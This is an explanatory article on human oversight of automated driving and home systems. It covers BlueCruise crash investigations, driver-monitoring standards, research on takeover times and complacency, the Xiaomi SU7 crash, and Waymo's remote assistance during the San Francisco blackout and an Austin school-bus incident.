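| Behaviour | 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP, 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Many short looks away | No alert | Must detect 10 seconds away in any 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated short looks |
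| Phone at the top of the wheel | Counted as watching the road | Must detect phone use |

The three-second rule would not have caught the San Antonio driver's final glances, because none lasted that long, but the rule on repeated glances could have. A driver who looks away for four of every five seconds reaches that rule's ten-second limit in 12 or 13 seconds. The NTSB estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, though the period must have been slightly longer, because the alert 29 seconds before impact followed at least five seconds of looking away. A monitor that followed Euro NCAP's rule might therefore have warned him before the crash, unless he had looked at the road for two full seconds between glances.

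Automation bias can be just as dangerous as using a phone, and even a perfect eye tracker could miss it, because a tracker only measures where a driver is looking. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues tested drivers on a track in a car that steered itself reliably until it met an object in its path. Although the drivers had been told about the system's limits and reminded to supervise it, 21 of 76 crashed while looking straight at the object, many of them apparently because they expected the car to deal with it.

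The Mach-E's monitor was also not designed to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. In the San Antonio driver's image, one eye appears closed and the other half open. The image may show only a blink, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue, but the monitor could not have distinguished a blink from drowsiness.

### From control rooms to family cars

Bainbridge wrote about trained employees, but her argument about monitoring also applies to BlueCruise, which anyone with a licence can use. Fatigue after half an hour does not explain the Philadelphia or San Antonio crashes, though. In Philadelphia, the car had been in hands-free mode for only 86 seconds when it crashed. The San Antonio driver had been on the road for less than half an hour and had switched modes several times.

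Competing tasks explain these crashes better, as they did in Parasuraman's experiments. An employer assigns most of an operator's other tasks, and a supervisor can take some of them away, but a driver can add a task at any moment by picking up a phone. Studies cited by the NTSB found that drivers are more likely to do other things when using Level 2 systems than when driving manually. In one of these studies, by Mueller and colleagues (2025), people using a system that required hands on the wheel got a first warning for taking them off every 3.2 miles on average.

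Training does less to prevent complacency than people might expect. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and found that both experts and novices became complacent and that simple practice did not remove the problem. The San Antonio driver had bought his car new and driven it almost 12,000 miles, and the NTSB found that he understood what BlueCruise could and couldn't do.

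Experience can even mislead a driver, because a year without trouble may feel like strong evidence but is far too little to justify looking away. Suppose he had used BlueCruise for all 12,000 of those miles without a dangerous error. By the same rule of thumb that applies to Waymo and school buses, he could be 95% confident only that such errors happened less than once every 4,000 miles. At that rate, someone who drove 12,000 assisted miles a year would average three dangerous errors a year.

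Experience also misleads drivers. BlueCruise slows for moving traffic on almost every trip, so they learn that it brakes for cars ahead. The manual left out the exception for stopped cars when the driver is going faster than 65 mph, and drivers have little chance to discover it themselves.

Bainbridge's point about fading skills applies less to these drivers, because people who use BlueCruise still drive manually on most other roads, and avoiding the Honda required only an ordinary lane change. Fading skills may become a bigger problem as Level 2 systems take over whole journeys. Her point about needing time to understand the situation applies much more strongly to drivers, because they have only seconds, while a plant operator may have minutes.

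### Misuse or predictable behaviour?

Ford spokesperson Amy Mast said the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and called alcohol impairment a key factor, according to ArcaMax.

There is a reasonable case for blaming misuse. Ford told drivers in the owner's manual to keep their eyes on the road at all times, and both drivers received an alert less than 30 seconds before impact. Other drivers reacted to the same stopped vehicles. The Philadelphia driver was also drunk and travelling 27 mph over the limit. Most BlueCruise trips end safely. By the end of 2025, Ford had reported three fatal crashes involving its partial automation, though such reporting is incomplete.

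But the absence of a defect doesn't show that the design was good. Ford designed the cruise control to ignore stopped vehicles when the car was moving at high speed, and designed the timer to reset after 0.2 seconds. Since 2016, long before Ford sold these cars, the NTSB had been investigating crashes in which drivers using Level 2 systems stopped paying attention. In the first of those crashes, a Tesla driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

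The best evidence that design affects overreliance comes from comparisons between systems. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed owners of cars from three manufacturers and asked whether they were comfortable treating their systems as self-driving. Between 12% and 52% said they were, depending on the manufacturer. The brands may attract different kinds of people, so this comparison isn't conclusive. Reagan and colleagues (2025) avoided part of that problem by comparing two generations of a system from one manufacturer. Drivers did considerably more activities unrelated to driving when they used the later one, which steered for longer without interruption.

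In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Victor Riley called users' overreliance on automation "misuse". They used "abuse" for automating a task without enough regard for how it affects the people who must work with it. Both can contribute to the same crash.

One way to weigh these explanations is to imagine the same driver in a different car. The design explanation is strong in the San Antonio crash, where a sober man who knew the system used the car's own navigation screen and stayed within the monitor's limits for the last five seconds before the crash. A stricter monitor might have prevented it, but he had already returned to the screen after two alerts, so a third might not have been enough.

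It is weaker in Philadelphia, because a driver that drunk might have crashed in any car. A better phone detector might only have made her put the phone down. Limiting her speed would probably have helped more. Ford offered a cruise control that followed speed limits, but BlueCruise did not require it, and drivers could set it up to 20 mph over the limit. Even with it on, she could have entered the 45 mph work zone at 65 mph. The NTSB said the collision warning and automatic braking would have been more likely to help at 45 mph.

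The NTSB asked Ford for two changes:

- New cars' monitors should warn drivers about many short distractions, distinguish the road from a phone in front of it, and time their alerts to keep drivers' eyes off the road as briefly as possible.
- BlueCruise should run only with automatic emergency braking switched on, and should limit speeding more tightly. Drivers can currently turn that braking off while using BlueCruise.

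The NTSB also asked NHTSA to require better monitors in all new cars with Level 2 systems, and repeated an earlier request for technology that detects drunk drivers. It said the Department of Transportation should issue guidelines, including maximum speeds that reflect what these systems can handle. The NTSB cannot order any of these changes, but in letters dated April 14, 2026, it asked for replies within 90 days (NTSB, 2026).

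Ford told Reuters that the recommendations would be under "serious consideration", according to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*. That does not commit it to either change. Meanwhile, Levin reports in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* that Ford plans to extend hands-free driving to more non-highway roads and, within a few years, to whole journeys with traffic lights and pedestrians. Drivers would still have to supervise throughout.

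Stricter monitoring has drawbacks. A chime that sounds whenever a driver checks a mirror would be infuriating, and people learn to ignore alarms that are usually wrong. The NTSB favours keeping drivers involved as well as monitoring them, and points to research on systems that let the driver and the software steer together. These hold the lane less precisely but keep drivers more engaged. Only systems that require hands on the wheel offer this benefit, so hands-free driving rules out one of the more promising remedies. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said hands-free systems are convenient but don't improve safety, because people rely on them too much (Funk, 2026, *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer*).

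### Overreliance at home

There is much less evidence of overreliance on home devices, and most of it is indirect. During the Amazon outage of October 2025, some people could not set their alarms and others could not adjust their beds. This shows that they depended on the devices, but not that they depended on them too much. A 14-hour outage is only 0.16% of a year, so going without a backup is reasonable for a bedside lamp, but it is not reasonable for an alarm that reminds someone to take insulin.

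There is better evidence that people don't watch their thermostats closely. When Xcel Energy changed the temperature settings in Colorado homes in 2020, more than half of the participants surveyed apparently did not know it was happening. But the changes were only 4°F, and nobody had asked the residents to monitor the settings, so this hardly counts as complacency.

Automation bias may be the greater danger at home, because people often check a device by looking at an app. If the app shows that the front door is locked, few people will go downstairs to try the handle. The home agent that changed a disconnected plug's status to "online" showed how an app can come to display a false status, but the experiment had no residents, so it did not test whether people would believe it. A direct test would be to show people a false "locked" status and count how many check the door.

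Bainbridge's question about who notices a failed alarm applies almost directly to homes. When the floor is dry, a leak sensor with a dead battery is as silent as a working one. Unless the software reports the lost connection, the resident can discover the failure only by testing the sensor, and after two years without an alarm, testing it seems unnecessary.

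## Taking back control in time

A driver who has looked away from the road may still look up in time to react. Whether she avoids a crash depends on how much she has to do to get the car out of danger and how far it travels meanwhile.

In a takeover, a human in the car resumes control from the driving system, with or without a prompt from the system. Suppose a driver is looking at a screen as her car approaches a stopped car in its lane. She has to notice the stopped car, understand that it isn't moving and that her own car isn't braking, choose between braking and changing lanes, press the pedal or turn the wheel, and then steady the car so that the manoeuvre doesn't itself cause an accident. These stages can overlap, and she may start to brake while she is still working out what she is looking at.

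### Requested takeovers and silent failures

When a Level 3 car asks its driver to take over, the time budget is how long the car would then take to reach the hazard if it kept its speed and lane. Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually record this input when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026). The car may still be heading for the hazard when takeover time ends.

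A silent failure triggers no takeover request, so the driver's time budget in effect starts when the hazard comes into view, and she may use up most of it without knowing it has started. In the San Antonio crash, the time budget was about 12 seconds.

### How far the car travels

The distance a car needs to stop has two parts, one for the delay before braking and one for the braking itself:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

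The Ford in San Antonio was travelling at 74.7 mph, or 33.4 metres per second. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by about 7 metres per second every second. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, the car travels 50 metres before the brakes come on and 80 metres while braking, about 130 metres in total. Each extra second of delay adds about 33 metres. At 45 mph, the speed limit in the Philadelphia work zone, the total with the same 1.5-second delay would be 59 metres.

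Based on these numbers, the San Antonio driver could probably have stopped even after his second alert for looking away. The Honda was then about 270 metres ahead, so he had 5.7 seconds to start braking. To stop completely, he had to brake by the time he was 80 metres from the Honda, about 2.4 seconds before impact. If he had braked a second later, he would still have hit it at 48 mph. If the next lane was free, changing lanes might have needed less room than stopping.

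### How long drivers take to respond

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles on takeovers. They cite a meta-analysis by Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019), in which the studies' mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

Drivers take longer to retake control in heavy traffic. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), young drivers with nothing else to do averaged 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Doing something else while the car drives also tends to slow people down, especially if it requires thought. The evidence on age is mixed. Drivers respond more slowly when they have more time to take over, and faster when the situation looks urgent.

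Averages don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers matter most for safety. Researchers often use a time budget of 7 seconds. At 33.4 metres per second, the problem is then 234 metres ahead. Braking takes 80 metres, which leaves 4.6 seconds for the takeover. A driver who brakes hard after 2.72 seconds will stop with 63 metres to spare.

In a study by Melcher and colleagues (2015), however, the slowest driver took 6.7 seconds. With 7 seconds' warning, someone that slow would start braking 10 metres from the obstacle and hit it at about 70 mph. Melcher's drivers had 10 seconds, so they might have reacted faster with less time.

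Researchers recommend time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds for taking over. Liang and colleagues propose that cars should instead predict how long each driver will need and add a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended budget exceeded the typical takeover time by an average of 6 seconds. If the budget is much longer, a driver who gets an alert and sees nothing wrong may treat it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues expect results to improve as the budget grows and then slowly get worse, a hypothesis for experiments to test.

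Even a perfect prediction of the driver's response doesn't give the driver more time, because the time available depends on how far ahead the sensors detect an obstacle. If a car travelling at 33.4 metres per second first detects an obstacle 100 metres away, the driver has 3 seconds to take over, even if they need longer.

### Why a fast response can be a bad one

Drivers usually respond faster when they have less time, but they also drive worse. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues (2013), the mean takeover time was 2.10 seconds when drivers had 5 seconds to respond and 2.89 seconds when they had 7. Liang and colleagues report that having little time leads to overreactions and poorer control. This may be partly because getting ready to steer or brake is largely a reflex that takes about the same time in different situations, while working out what is happening can take much longer.

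*Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the smell of peppermint can help drivers respond to a takeover request. In a simulator, 18 people did nothing but watch the road during at least 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving at a target speed of 90 km/h. Then they heard a beep, the signal to take over because a stationary vehicle was ahead. In some trials, an experimenter also released the scent, either at the beep or three seconds earlier.

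The table includes the smallest time to collision, which is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it.

| Reminder | Trials | Mean takeover time | Mean smallest time to collision | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beep only | 12 | 3.78 s | 2.36 s | 6 |
| Scent released at the beep | 13 | 3.18 s | 1.88 s | 7 |
| Scent released 3 s before the beep | 8 | 2.12 s | 2.98 s | 3 |

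Drivers who got the scent at the same time as the beep responded 0.6 seconds sooner than those who got only the beep, yet on average they came closer to hitting the obstacle. The study is too weak to show that the scent made them drive worse, or to rank the reminders. The researchers lost 21 of the 54 planned trials to technical problems, had takeover times for only 26 of the rest, and tested each type of reminder in a different driving scenario. Drivers reported smelling the early scent in only two of the eight observations that used it.

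The overall collision rate is more informative. Sixteen of the 33 trials ended in a crash, although every driver received a request to take over and none had a phone or screen to look at. The scenario was deliberately demanding, so the rate on real roads should be much lower, but a request doesn't guarantee a successful takeover.

The later stages can also take much longer than the first response. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) gave 38 drivers spoken takeover requests in a simulator. When a pedestrian walked into the road, drivers took about 15 seconds from their first input to stop, change lanes or pass the hazard. They took about 8.6 seconds when a crashed car blocked a lane.

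Having a conversation or doing a memory task beforehand did not significantly change these times. This is compatible with the evidence that such tasks delay the first response, because Azimi and colleagues started measuring only after that response. A longer manoeuvre isn't necessarily worse, because slowing down and waiting for a pedestrian is often right.

### Failures without an alert

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports on 48 drivers who faced silent failures in a simulated Level 2 car. Each drove through a town where the car failed to react to six hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. Each hazard, or a clue to it, was visible for 8 to 15 seconds.

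Drivers did nothing in 32 of the 218 events with a recorded outcome, or about 15%. When drivers did take over, they had an average of 1.1 seconds left before the collision. That is just enough time to stop from 30 mph, which requires braking hard about one second before impact. At 74.7 mph, a driver needs 2.4 seconds, more than twice the time available.

The simulator counted a takeover as successful once a driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake by more than 10%, and then skipped the rest of the event. The experiment therefore did not test whether the drivers would have stopped, and some of the takeovers counted as successful might have ended in a crash.

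Drivers had 0.59 seconds less to spare at night than by day, and were also less likely to take over at all. They had 1.06 seconds more to spare when the hazard was visible from the start than when something hid it at first.

Some drivers had a windshield display that drew boxes around the objects the car had detected. If a pedestrian had no box, the driver could tell that the car had missed him. Drivers with this display reported better awareness of the situation than those without it, and drivers who reported better awareness took over more often. The display itself showed no significant effect after adjustment for awareness. Displays that also showed the car's planned path increased drivers' trust in the car, which may not help when the car is failing. Only 12 drivers used each type of display, so these comparisons are tentative.

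All the drivers had practised one silent failure beforehand and knew that the car might miss something. Drivers who have had months of trouble-free trips would probably do worse.

### What simulators miss

Simulators let researchers stage failures that would be too dangerous on a road. But nobody can get hurt in a simulator, and volunteers expect something to happen. It is hard to say which way this biases the results, since on a real road danger may make people respond faster and surprise may make them slower.

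Liang and colleagues calculated a mean takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. This is less than half the 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis, possibly in part because manufacturers often use trained staff to test their cars.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied ordinary trips with Level 2 systems. They collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Because the system had not requested many of these takeovers, Wang and Zhou measured from the moment the assistance switched off. They excluded cases where the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light, which left 6,206 takeovers.

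In 2,031 of these cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it.

The time to collision can fall even while a driver's braking is helping, because braking takes time to have an effect. Suppose a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 4 seconds. The driver brakes gently, reducing the closing speed by 1 metre per second every second. After one second, the gap is 30.5 metres and the closing speed is 9 metres per second, so the time to collision has fallen to 3.4 seconds.

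To make it rise from the start, she would have to reduce the closing speed at a rate greater than:

closing speed² / gap = 10² / 40 = 2.5 metres per second squared

When drivers braked, the average time to collision was shortest about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off. Wang and Zhou estimate that about three-quarters of the 2,031 conflicts were over within five seconds, meaning that the car had stopped closing on the one ahead or had regained its earlier margin. Whether stepping in helped is unclear, because their data cannot show what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on.

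Silent failures may have led to some of these takeovers. In a separate review of 749 safety-critical cases, 323 involved a car rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path. In 97 of those, the vehicle was visible on video, but the car's recorded data left it out, showed it late or didn't match the video. The recordings don't show whether a sensor or the software was at fault.

Some of the data came from volunteers who record their trips with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and these volunteers may be more attentive than most drivers. A bigger limitation is that every clip contains a takeover. The drivers in San Antonio and Philadelphia never took over, so crashes like theirs would not appear in the data.

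### The Xiaomi crash

On the night of March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on an expressway in Anhui province, China, and caught fire. Three university students died. Gizmochina (2025) reported the sequence of events from data that Xiaomi had given the police.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Driver assistance is on, at 116 km/h (72 mph) |
| 22:44:24 | The system detects an obstacle, issues a warning and starts to slow the car |
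| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steers 22 degrees left and applies 31% braking |
| 22:44:26 | The driver steers 1 degree right and applies 38% braking |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier at about 97 km/h (60 mph) |

The driver responded about a second after the warning, much faster than the 2.72-second average in the meta-analysis. But the warning came only about two to four seconds before the impact, less than even the shortest lead time that researchers recommend.

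If the driver had braked at 7 metres per second squared one second after the warning, stopping from 116 km/h would have taken about 106 metres. The car covered roughly 60 to 120 metres between the warning and the impact, so it could have stopped completely only if the impact came near the end of Xiaomi's two-second range.

Harder braking could still have made the impact less severe. The car slowed by only 19 km/h, at an average of 1.3 to 2.6 metres per second squared. The driver may not have realised how close the barrier was, or may have limited the braking while trying to steer around it, and the published figures fit either explanation.

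Xiaomi said that the car's other safeguard, automatic emergency braking, did not activate because it could not detect that type of barrier.

The driver may have had more time to react than the warning gave. Shen, in *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three*, reports that the roadworks had diverted traffic into the opposite lane, and someone watching the road might have seen this well before the car reacted. Fortune (2025) reports that the car had issued alerts during the trip because the driver apparently wasn't holding the wheel. The timeline does not give the distance at which the roadworks or the barrier became visible, so we cannot calculate how much time an attentive driver would have had.

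News reports of Xiaomi's statement also differ on how the takeover began. According to Shen, the driver took over, while SpaceDaily reports that the car handed control to the driver. A driver who takes over has already noticed a problem, but one who is handed control may have to start from the first stage. All the timings come from Xiaomi, which has an interest in how people interpret them. Tongling officials set up their own investigation.

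### Hours to act, but nobody at home

Home controllers usually leave people far more time to step in than cars do. If a controller wrongly turns off the heating in January, a house at 18°C that loses half a degree an hour will take 26 hours to cool to 5°C, when the pipes may soon be at risk of freezing. A resident would feel the cold long before then and could turn the heating back on in a minute. But if the family is away for a week, nobody will notice during those 26 hours.

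A phone alert can warn the family that something is wrong, but they still have to complete the other stages. From a distance, it may be hard to tell whether the heating is off or the temperature sensor is broken. The app may depend on the same server that caused the problem, in which case they need a neighbour with a key. Someone should then check that the house is warming up, since the app may show only that it sent the command.

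Some decisions in a smart home leave almost no time for a person to override them. If a controller unlocks the front door while a burglar is standing outside, an alert to an owner in another city is little use, even if she reads it at once. Heating is easier to protect. A separate frost thermostat wired to the boiler can start it when the temperature falls to about 5°C, without needing the home controller, the internet or anyone at home.

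## Remote assistance for driverless cars

A driverless car has no driver on standby, but the company operating it usually keeps staff on duty elsewhere who can help when the software has low confidence in what to do. In remote assistance, these staff answer queries from the car or suggest a path, without steering it continuously.

Much of the public information about remote assistance comes from letters that seven companies wrote in February and March 2026 to Edward Markey, a US senator investigating it. Markey's office published the letters together. The first is *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from a company that runs driverless trucks.

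### How a car asks for help

Suppose a Waymo car reaches roadworks where the cones are in an odd pattern, and its software can't determine which lane is closed. The car sends that question to a pool of remote workers. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the worker who receives it sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video. Many questions are multiple choice. The software adds the worker's answer to its other information and decides how to drive.

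The car keeps processing the scene while it waits for a remote worker to answer. According to Waymo's letter, the software resolves the vast majority of requests itself before anyone answers. After helping a car, the worker returns to the pool and may next help one in another city, so nobody watches one car for a whole trip.

Some requests are trivial, such as checking whether the cabin is clean. In harder cases, a worker can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path around an obstacle. The software can reject the path or delay taking it. In one of Waymo's examples, the car waited because a cyclist was about to ride into the proposed path. If nothing works, a roadside crew has to drive the car away.

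Remote workers also help after crashes. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road from between stopped vehicles near a school. She had minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) records that a remote worker in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb.

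### Advice and remote driving

In remote driving, a person steers, accelerates and brakes from a distance, so any delay in the connection is dangerous. If video takes a quarter of a second to reach the driver and the command takes another quarter of a second to get back, a car at 65 mph travels 14.5 metres in that time, even if the driver reacts instantly. At 10 mph, it travels 2.2 metres.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has a tool for moving a stopped car at 2 mph onto the shoulder of a fast road, but by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

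Tesla gives its remote workers more control, letting them drive a robotaxi directly if everything else has failed. They can take over only when the car is stationary or barely moving, and the software then limits them to 10 mph.

Tesla's approach can clear a stuck car without sending a crew, but Tesla must keep intruders from using the same controls. Waymo's approach avoids that risk but sometimes leaves the car stuck. In KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), San Francisco fire official Patrick Rabbitt said that remote workers cannot always move a stalled Waymo, so firefighters have to.

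In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman argues that Waymo's assistants are human drivers "in a very real sense", though not full remote operators. The dispute is partly about what to call these workers. An assistant who never touches a steering wheel can still determine whether a car enters an intersection.

### Who answers, and how quickly

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one worker for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The fleet had grown to 4,000 cars by October. The same number of workers would then mean about one for every 57 cars, though Waymo may have hired more people since February.

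The table combines information from the companies' letters with figures from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Senate inquiry's report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way, in milliseconds (ms), and excludes the worker's thinking time.

| Company | Where the workers are | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given |
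| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad (medians) |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst |

About half of Waymo's remote workers are in the Philippines. The inquiry's report criticizes this because distance lengthens the delay, and cites research suggesting that a 300 ms delay can make remote driving dangerous. But these workers give advice rather than drive, and Waymo says a reply takes "a matter of seconds" on average, so an extra tenth of a second each way makes little difference. The software also brakes in emergencies without waiting for them.

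The inquiry's concern about licences is more persuasive. Waymo requires its workers in the Philippines to hold a Philippine driver's licence, not an American one. It says it trains them on the road rules of the places they serve and retests all its remote workers every six months. Whether that is enough depends on the task. Answering a question about who must stop at an intersection requires knowledge of local law, while noticing a dirty cabin does not.

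### What the companies withheld

All seven companies refused to tell the inquiry how often their workers help the cars. Waymo also withheld its incident records, its internal manuals and the number of cars per worker, which it called confidential. However, anyone can calculate a rough average number of cars per worker from the figures Waymo published the same day.

Companies raised some reasonable objections to publishing a raw count of requests. Waymo argued that the count is a poor measure of its software, since most requests need no answer. May Mobility said the companies' figures were not comparable and could mislead. A car that requests a cleanliness check after every trip would indeed look worse than one that rarely requests help but is stuck when it does.

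Companies could publish better figures on remote assistance, such as how often a car had to wait for a remote worker's answer before it could move, and how long the slowest 1% of answers took. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether a driverless service needs human help every ten miles or every thousand.

Markey published the report on March 31, 2026, and urged federal safety officials to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

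### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. A car could usually do this alone, but sometimes it sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, then waited until someone answered.

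This worked for several hours. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. In a filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) says it detected the first dark signals around noon and had no notable problems with them in the early hours of the outage. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above the usual number. Answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark intersections while traffic built up behind them. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. and started parking its cars or calling them back to the depot. It resumed most of the service the next day.

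Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition of needing outside help. One car could stop several times, so some accounts, including KQED's, appear to confuse stops with cars when they describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

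Among the remaining stops, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority counts at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve. It says at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation.

Waymo's separate telephone line for emergency services was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and one spent 53 minutes on hold. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he called Waymo's chief executive to ask the company to take its cars off the road immediately.

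At first, outsiders had to guess at the cause. Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith also considered that the cars might have rejected the workers' advice, or that Waymo might have been managing its queue of requests badly. Three days after the blackout, Waymo said that a spike in requests had created a backlog. It later claimed that the number of stops was confidential, then disclosed it three weeks after that, on January 30.

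### How the queue grew

Waymo's filing doesn't say how many requests arrived that evening or how many people were answering them, so the numbers below are invented.

Suppose 20 workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they clear 40 a minute. If 30 requests arrive each minute, hardly any car waits long. If 60 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes:

requests waiting = (60 − 40) × 15 = 300

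wait for a new request = 300 / 40 = 7.5 minutes

Workers still take 30 seconds to answer each request. Requests have only doubled, but the wait has grown from seconds to minutes, long enough for a stopped car to block an intersection through several traffic light cycles.

The queue also lasts longer than the surge that caused it. If requests fall back to 30 a minute, the workers can reduce the backlog by only 10 a minute, so they need another half hour to clear it.

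A real queue can be worse, because a waiting car may block others, which then stop and send requests of their own. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others, and pointed out that the blocking cars might have to move first. Answering requests in order of arrival would then waste time on cars that were still blocked.

A company that staffs remote assistance for ordinary days will probably have too few people in a blackout. On an ordinary day, one car's trouble has little to do with another's, so total demand stays fairly steady. If requests arrived independently at an average of 30 a minute, fewer than one minute in 100,000 would bring 60 or more. But because the cars share software, a power cut makes hundreds of them across the fleet uncertain about the same thing at the same time, as in a common-mode failure.

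### Waymo's changes

Sending fewer requests works faster than hiring more people. In the invented example, raising the staff to 30 would only stop the queue from growing, and 300 cars would still be waiting. If the cars instead sent only 10 requests a minute, the original 20 workers would clear the backlog in 10 minutes.

Waymo's main change follows this approach by letting the company mark part of a city as having a blackout, which gives cars there more information about the dark signals and reduces the number of requests. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents and its training for people who answer the emergency line, but it would not say how many workers it had added. From July 1, 2026, a California law requires that first responders be able to reach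 a human operator within 30 seconds.

If cars ask for help less often, they will cross more intersections with dark signals without a human check. Waymo introduced the check out of caution when its service was new, and says its cars crossed 7,000 dark signals in the blackout without incident. By the rule of three, this shows with 95% confidence only that incidents occur less than once in about 2,300 crossings. Workers approved some of those crossings, so the evidence for unassisted crossings is even weaker.

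A car could also move somewhere safer while it waits for a remote worker. Aurora requires that its trucks remain safe even if no worker responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. A Waymo that had waited a minute could move out of the intersection and park if there was room.

Smith thinks this affects how the cars should be classified. If a car pauses in a live traffic lane in a way that a human driver would not, he says, it arguably belongs at Level 3 because it isn't reaching a safe state without human help. He has spent years urging SAE to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

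Remote workers can't solve every mass stoppage, because however quickly they respond, they can't move a car with a flat battery. In July 2026, Waymo cars stuck in holiday traffic in San Francisco ran out of battery and blocked roads for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*).

### The wrong answer in Austin

In the blackout, the answers came too late. In Austin, Texas, a worker answered in time but was wrong.

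At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. It was daylight, and the weather was clear. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.

The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car drove on past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus illegally during the stop, four of them before the Waymo. Nobody was hurt.

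The NTSB is still investigating and hasn't said why the worker was wrong. The wording of the question may have contributed, because it combined two questions: whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A worker who thought the answer to either was no would have replied "No". The worker may also have seen other drivers passing the bus and concluded that passing was allowed.

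The Senate inquiry asked in its report whether the worker had a US licence and whether a slow connection had supplied outdated information. Overseas staffing is an unlikely explanation, since the NTSB found that the worker was in Michigan. A normal delay is also unlikely to have mattered. The bus was standing still with its arms out, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have looked almost the same.

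The report makes a stronger point when it notes that all seven companies had said their software would ignore a dangerous suggestion, but this car did not. This is probably because the software can check some kinds of advice much better than others. If a worker proposes a path through a cyclist, the sensors can detect the cyclist. But this car sent a question about the bus because its software could not answer it confidently, so the software had little basis for overruling the worker's answer. The road ahead was apparently clear, so a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong.

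The car had also stopped safely, as the law required, before it requested help, and the human's answer led it to pass the bus. Waiting unnecessarily would have caused a short delay, while passing a loading school bus could have killed a child. A "No" should therefore require more evidence than a "Yes".

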